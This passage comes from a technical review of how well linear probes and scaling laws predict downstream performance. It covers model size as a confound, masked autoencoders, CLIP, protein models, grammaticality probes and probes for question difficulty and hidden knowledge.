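Tight clusters matter because accuracy is an average of probabilities, while scaling laws usually describe average loss. If the loss on a question's correct answer is L, the model gives that answer with probability e^(−L). Two questions with losses of 1.5 and 1.6 have an average probability of 0.21, which matches the probability at their average loss, e^(−1.55). Losses of 0.1 and 3 also average 1.55, but they give an average probability of 0.48. A curve based on average loss therefore works well only when the questions are similar in difficulty.

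Xu and colleagues kept only the clusters whose curves rose clearly and did not level off too low. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, those clusters contained just 53% of the questions. They extended each curve to the 70B model's computation, averaged the predicted scores, and used a smooth curve to convert that average into a prediction for the full benchmark. The table gives the prediction errors across eight benchmarks, in percentage points.

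| Forecasting method | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Full clustering method | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| K-means clusters, without the final conversion | 2.24 | 5.26 |
| One exponential curve per benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| One curve per benchmark made of several power laws | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Forecasting loss first, then accuracy from loss | 5.29 | 9.39 |

The clustering algorithm made a large difference to the error. When ordinary k-means replaced the method's own clustering algorithm, the full method's mean error was 3.06 points, hardly better than fitting one curve to the whole benchmark. With standard MeanShift, the mean error was 2.51 points.

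These forecasts are good, but they cover only one target model. The final conversion also used the scores of Qwen2-72B, an existing model about as large as the target, so the forecasts don't rest on small models alone. Xu and colleagues state that the target's own results were not used in the clustering, but their appendix describes vectors with nine entries, and there were only eight smaller models.

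The method did less well on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (32 billion) for each token. With the clusters from the original models, the mean error over seven benchmarks was 3.11 points, compared with 3.95 for a single exponential curve, but the largest error was slightly higher, at 8.11 points compared with 7.86. Xu and colleagues suspect that questions that get easier together in one architecture do so less reliably in another, so a forecast for a new design may need small models of that design.

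## Checking probe scores against transfer and fine-tuning results

Within a model family, almost every measure rises with model size, so a plot of fine-tuning accuracy against probe accuracy can be close to a straight line even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

### When size creates the correlation

Suppose a researcher has four models at each of three sizes, and models of the same size differ in their random seeds or training text. Each cell of this invented table gives a model's probe accuracy, then its fine-tuned accuracy, in per cent.

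| Size (parameters) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 60, 40 | 60, 44 | 64, 40 | 64, 44 |
| 3 billion | 70, 50 | 70, 54 | 74, 50 | 74, 54 |
| 9 billion | 80, 60 | 80, 64 | 84, 60 | 84, 64 |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between probe accuracy and performance after fine-tuning is 0.94. Within each size it is exactly zero, because the models with higher probe accuracy do no better than the others. A researcher who had only model A at each size would find a perfect correlation and could not check whether it holds among models of the same size. Many model families offer just one model per size, which rules out this check.

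One remedy is partial correlation, which removes the part of each measure that a straight line in log size can predict and correlates what remains. If P is probe accuracy, T is task accuracy and S is log size, it equals

(r(P,T) − r(P,S) r(T,S)) / √((1 − r(P,S)²)(1 − r(T,S)²))

In the table, r(P,S) and r(T,S) are both 0.971. Their product is 0.943, the same as r(P,T), so the partial correlation between P and T, controlling for S, is zero. But with only 12 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6. The method can also mislead if both measures level off at large sizes, because a straight-line fit leaves their shared curve in the residuals, which can make the residuals correlate.

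Comparing models of a single size, as Wu and Papyan did with 21 copies of one model, avoids the straight-line assumption. The models' probe scores have to differ by more than the noise, or a real connection could go undetected.

Forecasting the fine-tuned accuracy of new models from their probe accuracy is also a good test, but only if the forecast is compared with one based on model size. Even a forecast with a small error may be no better than one from size alone. Suppose four 27-billion-parameter models continue the pattern, with probe accuracies of 90% or 94% and fine-tuned accuracies of 70% or 74%. When lines are fitted to the 12 smaller models, the one using probe accuracy misses the larger models' fine-tuned accuracy by 2.5 points on average, while the one using log size misses by 2.0.

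### Image GPT

In image GPT, the pixel-predicting models of Chen and colleagues, probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 41.9% at 76 million parameters to 54.5% at 455 million and 60.3% at 1.4 billion. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar rise in newer pixel-predicting models, from a peak of 32.7% in a set of models with up to 48 layers to 37.6% in a set with up to 64.

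Chen and colleagues also tracked each model during training and found that probe accuracy rose as the loss on unseen images fell. Size can't explain this trend because it stays fixed within each model, but longer training could have caused both changes. At equal loss, the larger models still had higher probe accuracy, so lower loss doesn't account for the whole benefit of size.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising the image resolution from 32×32 to 48×48 pixels increased probe accuracy from 60.3% to 65.2% and fine-tuned accuracy from 66.3% to 72.6%. The two scores rose together while the parameter count stayed fixed, although the higher resolution also required more computation.

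The result was different when Chen and colleagues trained a model of the same size to fill in hidden pixels, as the language model BERT does with words, instead of predicting the next pixel. Its probe accuracy on ImageNet was 6 points lower than the next-pixel model's, but its accuracy after fine-tuning was slightly higher, at 66.5%.

The number of labels also matters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fine-tuning on the full training set reached 99.0% accuracy, and a linear probe reached 96.3%. With only 40 labelled images, the linear probe averaged 73.2% and fine-tuning reached 42.1%, because the model quickly memorised the examples. Any claim that probe scores predict "transfer" should therefore include the number of labels used for the transfer.

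### Forecasting fine-tuned accuracy from three probe scores

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) is the most direct attempt to forecast fine-tuning results from probes. It held depth fixed by using 25 language models with 12 layers each. Five were ordinary pretrained models, such as RoBERTa. The other 20 were copies that the researchers had damaged by further training on scrambled Wikipedia text.

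They probed every layer for seven properties, such as the tense of a sentence or whether its subject is plural, which gave 84 probe accuracies per model. A linear regression then predicted fine-tuned accuracy from three of them:

predicted accuracy = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + θ₃s₃

They repeated this for six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and compared the error with that of a regression on random numbers. The error was 42% lower for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 48% lower for recognising paraphrases, and 73% to 81% lower for the other four tasks. Plain logistic regression reduced the error by 66% on average, nearly as much as the 67% from choosing the most accurate of seven types of classifier.

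These figures are too optimistic, because Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 possible sets of three probe accuracies for each task and reported the best. If all 84 probe accuracies were pure noise, about 180 of the sets would still explain more than half the variance among 25 models. Cross-validation, which tests each fit on models left out of it, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because they also used the cross-validated error to choose the set. This selection may account for much of the two smallest reductions, but those of 73% or more are too large for it to explain.

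The simpler version avoids the search by using one property at all 12 layers. It reduced error by an average of 38% to 43%, depending on the property, but the baseline was a regression on 12 random numbers, fitted to about 20 models. That regression overfits so badly that predicting the average score for every model would cut its error by about 42%. Measured against that 42%, all seven properties helped predict scores on judging grammaticality and spotting duplicate questions, but none helped predict scores on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

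Like size, the parent model a copy comes from can affect both its probe score and its task accuracy. RoBERTa and its damaged copies all scored above 90% on duplicate questions, while most other models scored around 80%. Ordinary cross-validation puts copies of the same parent in both the fitting and the test data, so a probe score that only identified the parent would still predict task accuracy well. Damage could also lower both probe and task accuracy without one depending on the other. A stricter test would leave out one parent and all its copies at a time.

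### Masked autoencoders

Masked autoencoders are the best-known example of models that fine-tune well but have modest probe scores. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of the patches in each image. They trained an encoder to process the visible patches and a smaller decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels. They discarded the decoder after pretraining, so changing its depth did not change the size of the probed network.

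Increasing the decoder from one block to eight raised the encoder's probe accuracy on ImageNet from 65.5% to 73.5%, but its fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. He et al. argue that a shallow decoder forces the encoder's last layers to specialise in reconstructing pixels, and that only fine-tuning can repurpose them. The effect of decoder depth may depend on the setup, since *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports higher probe accuracy with fewer decoder layers.

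Across the 19 distinct settings that He and colleagues list, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.5, or 0.35 without the worst setting. Their description of the measures as "largely uncorrelated" is therefore a little too strong.

Probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy disagree much more clearly when we compare training methods. *Stare at What You See* (2022) collects probe accuracies for several methods, and He and colleagues report fine-tuned accuracies for the same methods. All four models below are ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. DINO and MoCo v3 learn to give similar vectors to different views of one image, while the masked autoencoder and BEiT learn to fill in hidden patches.

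| Method | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| Masked autoencoder | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| BEiT | 56.7 | 83.2 |

Across methods, probe accuracy varies by 21.5 points and fine-tuned accuracy by 0.8, and the method with the best probe score is the worst after fine-tuning. According to *BEiT* (2021), methods like DINO do well on probes because they learn to combine the whole image into one vector, which is what a linear classifier needs. MILAN, a masked method that draws on the image-and-caption model CLIP, reaches 78.9% with a probe, so masking itself doesn't prevent a high probe score.

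Within each method, the larger model does better on both measures. From ViT-Base to ViT-Large, the masked autoencoder's probe accuracy rises from 68.0% to 75.8% and its fine-tuned accuracy from 83.6% to 85.9%. MoCo v3's probe accuracy rises from 76.7% to 77.6% and its fine-tuned accuracy from 83.2% to 84.1%. At both sizes, however, MoCo v3 has the higher probe accuracy and the lower fine-tuned accuracy. A study of model size within one method would not have shown that the two measures rank the methods differently.

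He and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only part of the network. Training the last of the encoder's 24 blocks raised accuracy from the probe's 73.5% to 81.0%, and training just the MLP in that block reached 79.1%. With one block trained, the masked autoencoder overtook MoCo v3. A small nonlinear step can therefore recover much of the information a linear probe misses. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where tuning one block came within 2% of the best accuracy. When a comparison of model sizes is meant to inform fine-tuning, reporting this one-block score next to the probe score would be an easy safeguard.

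### CLIP models with larger text encoders

CLIP models match images with captions using a vision encoder and a text encoder. In zero-shot classification, the model compares an image's vector with the vectors of text descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". A linear probe uses only the image vectors, not the text encoder.

In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained all 30 pairings of five vision encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million) on two datasets, of about 3 million and 12 million captioned images. They could therefore enlarge the text encoder without changing the size of the vision encoder or the probe applied to it.

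Larger text encoders either raised average probe accuracy over 31 tasks or left it unchanged. Zero-shot accuracy over 30 tasks usually peaked and then fell as the text encoder grew. With an 86-million-parameter vision encoder and the larger dataset, it was 38.2% with a 37-million-parameter text encoder and about 37.0% with a 145-million-parameter one. This was the smallest drop, but it persisted across three random seeds (p = 0.04). The drops were larger with smaller vision encoders, and the largest vision encoder showed no drop on the larger dataset.

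Char and colleagues explain the difference with two measurements on images and captions outside the training data. A larger text encoder spread the image vectors more evenly, which should help a linear classifier. It also moved images further from their own captions, which hurts zero-shot classification but doesn't affect a probe. Penalising large weights more heavily in the text encoder alone raised accuracy from 37.0% to 39.3%, so overfitting causes at least part of the loss. They expect the best text encoder size to increase with more and cleaner data, and their datasets are small for CLIP.

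Their regressions are a useful check on the size confound. When they predicted each combination's zero-shot accuracy from the other 29, total parameter count explained only 24% of the variance. A formula with separate terms for the two encoders explained 95%:

ŷ = (β₀ + β₁ log N_v) (1 − e^(−kN_t)) exp(−c (log(N_v/N_t) − r₀)²)

N_v and N_t are the sizes of the vision and text encoders. The first factor sets an upper limit that rises with the size of the vision encoder, the second levels off as the text encoder grows, and the third penalises a poor balance between the two sizes. The penalty was smallest when the vision encoder was about 2.1 times as large as the text encoder.

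The two geometric measurements explained 81% or 88% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset used to compute them. The formula based on size alone explained more, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results. In a harder test, they left out all the models that used a particular vision encoder and forecast their accuracy from the geometry. The forecasts captured the rise and fall in accuracy, but wrongly predicted a drop for the largest vision encoder.

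### Protein language models

Protein language models learn to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Biologists then use the models' representations to predict properties such as melting temperature, often by fitting a linear model on frozen features. In those cases the downstream score is itself a probe score, and it remains open whether that score improves with model size and pretraining.

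In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) ran 370 experiments on ten tasks, using two families of models with about 40 to 650 million parameters. They compared the pretrained models with untrained ones and with ones whose trained weights they had shuffled. They also tested every layer and, for one family, checkpoints from different stages of pretraining.

Performance improved with model size, layer depth and further pretraining only on the three tasks about a protein's local structure, such as whether part of the chain forms a helix. On five other tasks, pretrained models beat untrained ones, but accuracy did not keep improving in deeper layers or as the pretraining loss fell. Most of the gain came in the first three to five layers. Scores were usually below those of fully fine-tuned models, so there was still room for improvement. On the last two tasks, pretraining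 brought no clear benefit over the baselines.

Performance on three of the five tasks improved with model size, so Li and colleagues also tested untrained models of different sizes. On two of those three tasks, the untrained models improved by a similar proportion. Larger networks give a linear probe more random features to use, so a higher probe score doesn't necessarily mean that a larger model learned more. Probing untrained networks at every size, not only the largest, would show whether size alone can produce the improvement.

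Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025) tested a much wider range of model sizes, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*. They used Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, on around 40 datasets of mutated proteins and 12 properties of a more varied set of proteins. Larger models tended to do better, but models with around 600 million parameters were only slightly behind the largest. On the mutation data, the ESM-2 model with 150 million parameters slightly outperformed the one with 3 billion.

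Vieira and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of ESM-2 on 31 datasets. Fine-tuning gave higher scores than frozen features throughout, but the trend with size was the same. Scores levelled off at around 650 million parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter model was sometimes slightly worse. A lack of linear separability therefore can't be the only reason the larger models didn't perform better.

A shortage of labels may be part of the reason. The 15-billion-parameter model overtook the smaller ones only when there was enough data for Lasso to use more of the model's features, and most experimental datasets in biology are smaller than that. Training also mattered more than size in some comparisons. Every model in the newer ESM C family, including one with 300 million parameters, outperformed the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 model.

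### Downstream accuracy that levels off

Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, examined the same issue with over 4,800 image models of ten million to ten billion parameters. Other researchers had trained most of these models for their own purposes. Abnar and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on its pretraining task, classifying a very large set of labelled photographs, with its accuracy on other image tasks. For the main comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the model's frozen features with up to 25 examples per class, so the accuracy on the other tasks is also a probe score.

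As pretraining accuracy rose, downstream accuracy usually levelled off well short of 100%. They describe this with

e_D = k (e_U)^α + e_IR

where e_U is the pretraining error, e_D is the downstream error, and e_IR is the downstream error that would remain if the pretraining error reached zero. It plays a similar role to the floor in Zhai and colleagues' curve for vision probes. Mislabelled test images can't fully explain the floor, because it changed for the same task when Abnar and colleagues used a different pretraining dataset or more labelled examples.

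For the tasks that levelled off early, such as classifying tissue samples or satellite photographs of land use, the best layer also came before the end of the network. Removing the top layers didn't hurt performance on these tasks and sometimes improved it. Abnar and colleagues infer that the later layers lack the fine-grained features such tasks need. If so, better pretraining accuracy mostly improves features that these tasks don't use.

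They also varied model size, the amount of pretraining data and training time separately. All three moved the models along the same curve of downstream accuracy against pretraining accuracy, so once pretraining accuracy was known, size did little to help predict downstream accuracy. This differs from image GPT, where larger models had better probe scores at equal loss. The training objectives may explain the difference, because classifying photographs is much closer to the downstream tasks than predicting pixels is. The controlled runs also covered only four sizes, up to 324 million parameters.

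Even at a fixed model size, pretraining and downstream accuracy can move in opposite directions. A stronger penalty on the final classifier's weights during pretraining lowered pretraining accuracy but raised accuracy on some downstream tasks. Abnar and colleagues attribute this to the penalty pushing information from the classifier into the layers below, where a new linear classifier can use it.

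### Forecasting from loss or compute

A probe is worth adding to a forecast only if it improves on simpler predictors. For language models, these are usually pretraining loss and training compute, neither of which requires labels or access to the activations.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task performance to pretraining loss. In the favourable case, performance is a straight line in a simple transformation of the loss x:

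y = a e^(cx) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a line closely. On other tasks, performance fell, changed direction or jumped suddenly as the loss improved, or it had too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

The results also depended on details of the setup. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on code instead of web text, the ranking of two training datasets reversed for one question-answering task. Scores on a common-sense knowledge test followed a clean line in one study but changed direction in another, which used a different number of answer choices. For a third task, the trend disappeared in one study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A probe study with three or four model sizes could easily have the same problem.

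Later work obtained better fits by leaving out the loss. The power law in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, mentioned earlier, predicts accuracy Q directly from training computation C:

−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, the study first rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. If accuracy is 50% and α is 0.2, using ten times as much compute raises accuracy to about 65%.

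In forecasts for models with up to 17 billion parameters, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two methods that first predicted loss and then converted it to accuracy. The two-step methods often fitted the smaller models well but extrapolated badly, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. In the study's separate results for 12 benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was higher, at 4.7%, with errors ranging from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13% on a programming test.

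This is consistent with the 39% figure. The newer study used 12 popular benchmarks and one training recipe, and its fits left out models that scored within five percentage points of guessing. Lourie and colleagues counted every task in a broader collection, including those on which small models show no progress.

A probe could be most useful on tasks where small models score near chance. Those scores give a compute forecast little trend to extrapolate, but probe accuracy might already be rising. To test this, a researcher would forecast the downstream scores of larger, held-out models from compute alone and from compute plus probe score, then compare the errors. Zhu and colleagues came closest to such a test, but all their models had 12 layers.

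## Checking probe scores against a language model's own answers

A probe sometimes does much better than a language model's own answers, as in several of Manek's evaluation-awareness results, and sometimes worse. The way researchers compare the two can cause such a gap, so the scoring needs checking first.

### Same items, same kind of choice

Suppose a model gives a grammatical sentence a log probability of −20 and its ungrammatical counterpart −22. A second pair contains rarer words and gets −50 and −53. The model ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the best single log-probability threshold classifies only three of the four sentences correctly, and the AUROC is 0.75, because the grammatical sentence at −50 scores below the ungrammatical one at −22. Comparing within pairs cancels the effect of whatever the two sentences share, such as length or rare words. Scoring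 the model on pairs and the probe with a threshold therefore puts the probe at a disadvantage.

The choice of metric can determine whether the probe or the model's sentence probabilities look better. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, scored both by paired accuracy and by AUROC on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One test set was BLiMP, which has 67 datasets of sentence pairs, each for one grammatical contrast. On pairs like "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", Llama-3.2-1B's probabilities were higher for the grammatical sentence 99% of the time, and the probe's scores were higher for it 95% of the time. But the probe had the higher AUROC, at 0.80 against 0.68.

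The baseline has to match too. Guessing gets 50% on pairs, but a model that always answers "acceptable" gets 70.4% on CoLA, a set of single sentences with acceptability labels, because that share of the sentences is acceptable.

The comparison also depends on how researchers get the model's answer. They usually try the probe on every layer and keep the best one, so for a fair comparison they should also try several ways of getting an answer, such as per-token probabilities and questions with or without worked examples, and choose among them on separate data.

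### Grammaticality in 25 models

Li and Kim made this comparison over the widest range of sizes. They fitted mass-mean probes to 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on all of BLiMP. They repeated this 100 times with different training sentences. A probe counted as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes with shuffled labels, and by at least five points.

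The probe for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%), and the one for Qwen3-14B succeeded on 63 (94.0%). Every other model's probe succeeded on at least 27. Success doesn't require high accuracy, since 56% can be enough when shuffled labels give 50%. In a later experiment with five of the strongest models, the successful English probes averaged only about 67% accuracy.

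With a fixed threshold, the probes generally did worse than the models' probabilities did on pairs. When Li and Kim scored both on pairs, the probe trailed by up to 13.4 points in small models and led by up to 6.9 in large ones. The difference, probe minus probabilities, had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of model size. The probe did better on some contrasts in nearly all models, and the probabilities did better on others, so neither measure can replace the other.

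Li and Kim suggest that some of the grammatical information in a model's representations may never affect its output probabilities. If so, the amount of this unused information seems to grow with model size. But they probed only the last layer, which is seldom the best one. In Wu and Wei's truth probes, using the last layer lowered scores more for small models than for large ones, and a similar effect here would explain at least part of the trend.

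Wang and colleagues report similar results. They trained logistic regression probes on tens of thousands of sentences, making the ungrammatical ones by inserting, deleting or shuffling words at random. They chose the layer on separate data, and it was usually near the middle. On BLiMP pairs, the probes scored higher than the models' own probabilities in all six models. The lead was about 5 points even in Llama-3.2-1B, which has only 1 billion parameters, compared with 13 in Gemma-2-9B and 1 in OLMo-3-7B. The probe's AUROC on BLiMP was two or three hundredths higher in the larger Llama and Gemma models than in the smaller ones, while the AUROC of the probabilities stayed flat. This effect of scale is small and comes from only two sizes in each family.

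### Is the probe reading something else?

A grammaticality probe might actually detect how probable a sentence is, since ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable. Li and Kim tested this by fitting probes to grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn the wrong rule and fail on ordinary test sentences. Instead, average accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +6.1 points, depending on the model. Nearly all probes that had succeeded before still did, except in the smallest models.

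They also probed at different points in a sentence. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at "likes". Probes on the token before the error didn't detect it, but probes on the error itself or on the final punctuation mark often did. In the larger models, a probe fitted to one kind of error usually worked on others too, so it can't just have learned the pattern of one dataset.

Acceptability is harder to separate from grammaticality, because people also reject sentences that are implausible or hard to picture. Li and Kim tested grammaticality probes on 26 datasets about other properties, including plausibility, truth and emotional arousal. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of these tests, compared with 55.9% when they moved between grammatical contrasts. There is some overlap, so Li and Kim removed it from the probe's direction:

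θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

θ is the grammaticality direction, φ is the direction for the other property, and θ′ is θ with its component along φ removed. If θ is (3, 1) and φ is (0, 2), then θ′ is (3, 0), and moving along φ no longer changes the probe's score. Removing the average direction of the 26 datasets hardly affected the probes, and neither did removing the single most similar direction. Removing the average direction of 26 other grammaticality probes left them unable to detect grammaticality, which shows that the method can remove a signal that is present.

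Li and Kim's last experiment tested probes fitted to English on five other languages. Compared with probes fitted to each language itself, they were only slightly less successful in the Llama models but drastically less successful in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. The direction therefore generalizes quite well across languages in some models and much less well in others of similar size.

Wang and colleagues found that their probe was worse than sentence probability at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as a sentence about an actor winning an award from one about an actor winning a battle. Adding sentence probability to the probe's inputs did not consistently improve its detection of grammaticality.

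### Forecasting correct answers

Other probes are trained to predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will answer a question correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions, using models from three families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, and they predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did.

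In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) got a much poorer result from linear probes. They wanted to track a model's abilities during training using little compute, so they took saved checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and had each answer every question eight times. The probes learned to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. For the AUROC, a question counted as solved if at least half the answers were right. The table shows results for the checkpoint at 800,000 training steps.

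| Benchmark | Test questions | Forecast from loss | Linear probe | Small transformer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 14,000 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,300 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 1,400 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
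| MBPP (programming) | 250 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The linear probe is no better on average than a forecast from the model's loss, and it performs at chance on the two mathematics benchmarks. It does best on BBH, which combines many different tasks, so it may be distinguishing tasks rather than individual questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between representations and success is highly nonlinear.

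Unlike the linear probe, however, their transformer probe is nonlinear, reads every token at every layer and has its own attention, so it can do a fair amount of computation itself. It could even work out which questions are hard from the text alone, without using any information about the model being probed. Neither of their two baselines rules this out, but a transformer of the same size that sees only the text would.

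Two of their other results make this explanation more likely. A probe trained on the 200,000-step checkpoint still reached 0.75 on the final one, although the weights had changed a great deal. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a stable link between hidden states and correctness, but it could also be because hard questions tend to stay hard. They also added random noise to the weights of the 800,000-step checkpoint. The share of correct answers fell from 0.50 to 0.29, while the probe's forecast fell from 0.52 to 0.46, less than a third as much. The probe still ranked the questions about as well as before (AUROC 0.76).

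This may be good enough for monitoring. The probe cut the time to evaluate a checkpoint from 47 minutes to 3, and probes for another model, Apertus-8B, transferred to later checkpoints about as well. But the 0.79 is weak evidence about what OLMo-3 represents, and the 0.58 doesn't show that correctness is never linearly decodable.

Whether a nonlinear probe helps may depend on how much reasoning the model does after reading the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that MLP probes did little or no better than linear ones under standard decoding. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length before answering, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 and the MLP's was 0.76. But the MLP lost more accuracy than the linear probe when the target was the exact share of correct answers. No probe applied at the question can recover the part of the answer that is determined later, during long reasoning.

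### Question difficulty

If probes for correctness mostly detect hard questions, their scores should depend only weakly on model size. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used linear probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty directly. The difficulty ratings were based on human results for AMC, an American mathematics competition, and Codeforces, a programming contest site, and on how often language models had solved each problem for GSM8K. The scores below are rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty.

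| Model | AMC | Codeforces | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.504 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.860 | 0.734 | 0.533 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.549 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.839 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.843 | 0.622 | 0.508 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.833 | 0.566 | 0.369 |

The scores rise steadily with size in the Llama models, but in Qwen2.5-Coder the 32-billion-parameter model scores below the 0.5-billion-parameter one on all three sets. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law of the same form as Wu and Wei's, replacing probe error with the gap between each model's score and a perfect 1. Across all the models, the exponent α was 0.045 for AMC, 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K. Taken literally, the AMC fit implies that halving the gap would require a model about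 five million times as large, compared with 25 times for halving the error of Wu and Wei's truth probes on Qwen2.5. Model size explained only 40% of the variance in the AMC fit and 12% in the GSM8K fit, both on logarithmic scales.

A probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model ranks the difficulty of competition problems nearly as well as a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model, even though the smaller model presumably solves few of them. A problem's wording and topic probably reveal much of its difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty ratings better than ratings based on other models, but the two kinds of rating cover different problems. AMC problems may vary more in difficulty than GSM8K's school exercises, which would make them easier to rank.

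They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. After they removed the linear effect of training step, checkpoints with better AMC probes had higher accuracy (p < 0.001), and those with better GSM8K probes had slightly lower accuracy (p = 0.022). Model size can't explain these relationships because it stayed constant. But the checkpoints all come from a single training run, neighbouring ones are nearly the same model, and removing a linear trend can leave a shared nonlinear one, so the p-values are too low.

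### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

A probe's lead is most interesting when the label is a fact that the probe couldn't have learned from its own training data. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models about 1,700 questions each, such as who someone married or which company made a vehicle. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured knowledge as

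K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

They averaged K over the questions. Since every comparison is between answers to the same question, a probe gains nothing by recognising easy questions.

Four methods ranked the answers. Two used the model's probability of writing the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third used the probability the model gave to "correct" when prompted to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. The fourth used a linear probe on the representation of the question and answer together.

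One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Pairing each of the two correct answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Answer probability ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, the length-adjusted version in two, the direct question in five and the probe in all eight. However, the probe gave "Volvo" a score of only 0.08, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected that answer even though the probe ranked it above every incorrect one.

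Across all the questions, the probe beat the best of the other three methods for every model and question type, by a relative average of 40%. The lead was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

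The gains were much smaller when Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% for the model's default answer to 23.7%. Gemma had the largest lead in K but gained only 1.0 point, while Llama had the smallest and gained 3.3. The gains were small partly because a probe can't choose an answer the model never produces. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, average accuracy reached 32.0%.

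The study can't show whether this hidden knowledge grows with scale. All three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, because larger ones would have cost too much to test.

### What could explain the gap

Poor elicitation accounts for some of the gap between probe and answer. Asking directly whether an answer was correct always worked better than using the answer's probability. This is also why Llama's gap was so small; it would have been far larger with answer probability alone. Elicitation can also produce what looks like an effect of scale. When Wang and colleagues gave their models worked examples and asked whether sentences were grammatical, the small ones answered nearly at random on BLiMP. They may have been unable to use the examples, regardless of what they represented about grammar. If larger models are better at following a prompt, the gap will shrink with size even if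 their representations are no different.

The probe also has the advantage of training labels, which matter more for some tasks than others. Difficulty labels can teach a probe which kinds of question are hard, and it could learn this from any good representation of the text. One way to check for this is to predict one model's successes from a different model's activations. If that works equally well, the probe isn't using anything specific to the first model.

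In the study of hidden knowledge, the probe can't have learned who married whom in the test questions from its 2,000 training questions, and training on 1,000 worked almost as well. But it may have learned something besides correctness from the labels. The correct training answers matched the database's wording exactly, and the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual wording more likely. The probe may therefore give higher scores to answers that look like database entries, as the added correct answers do. Probing the answers without their questions would measure this.

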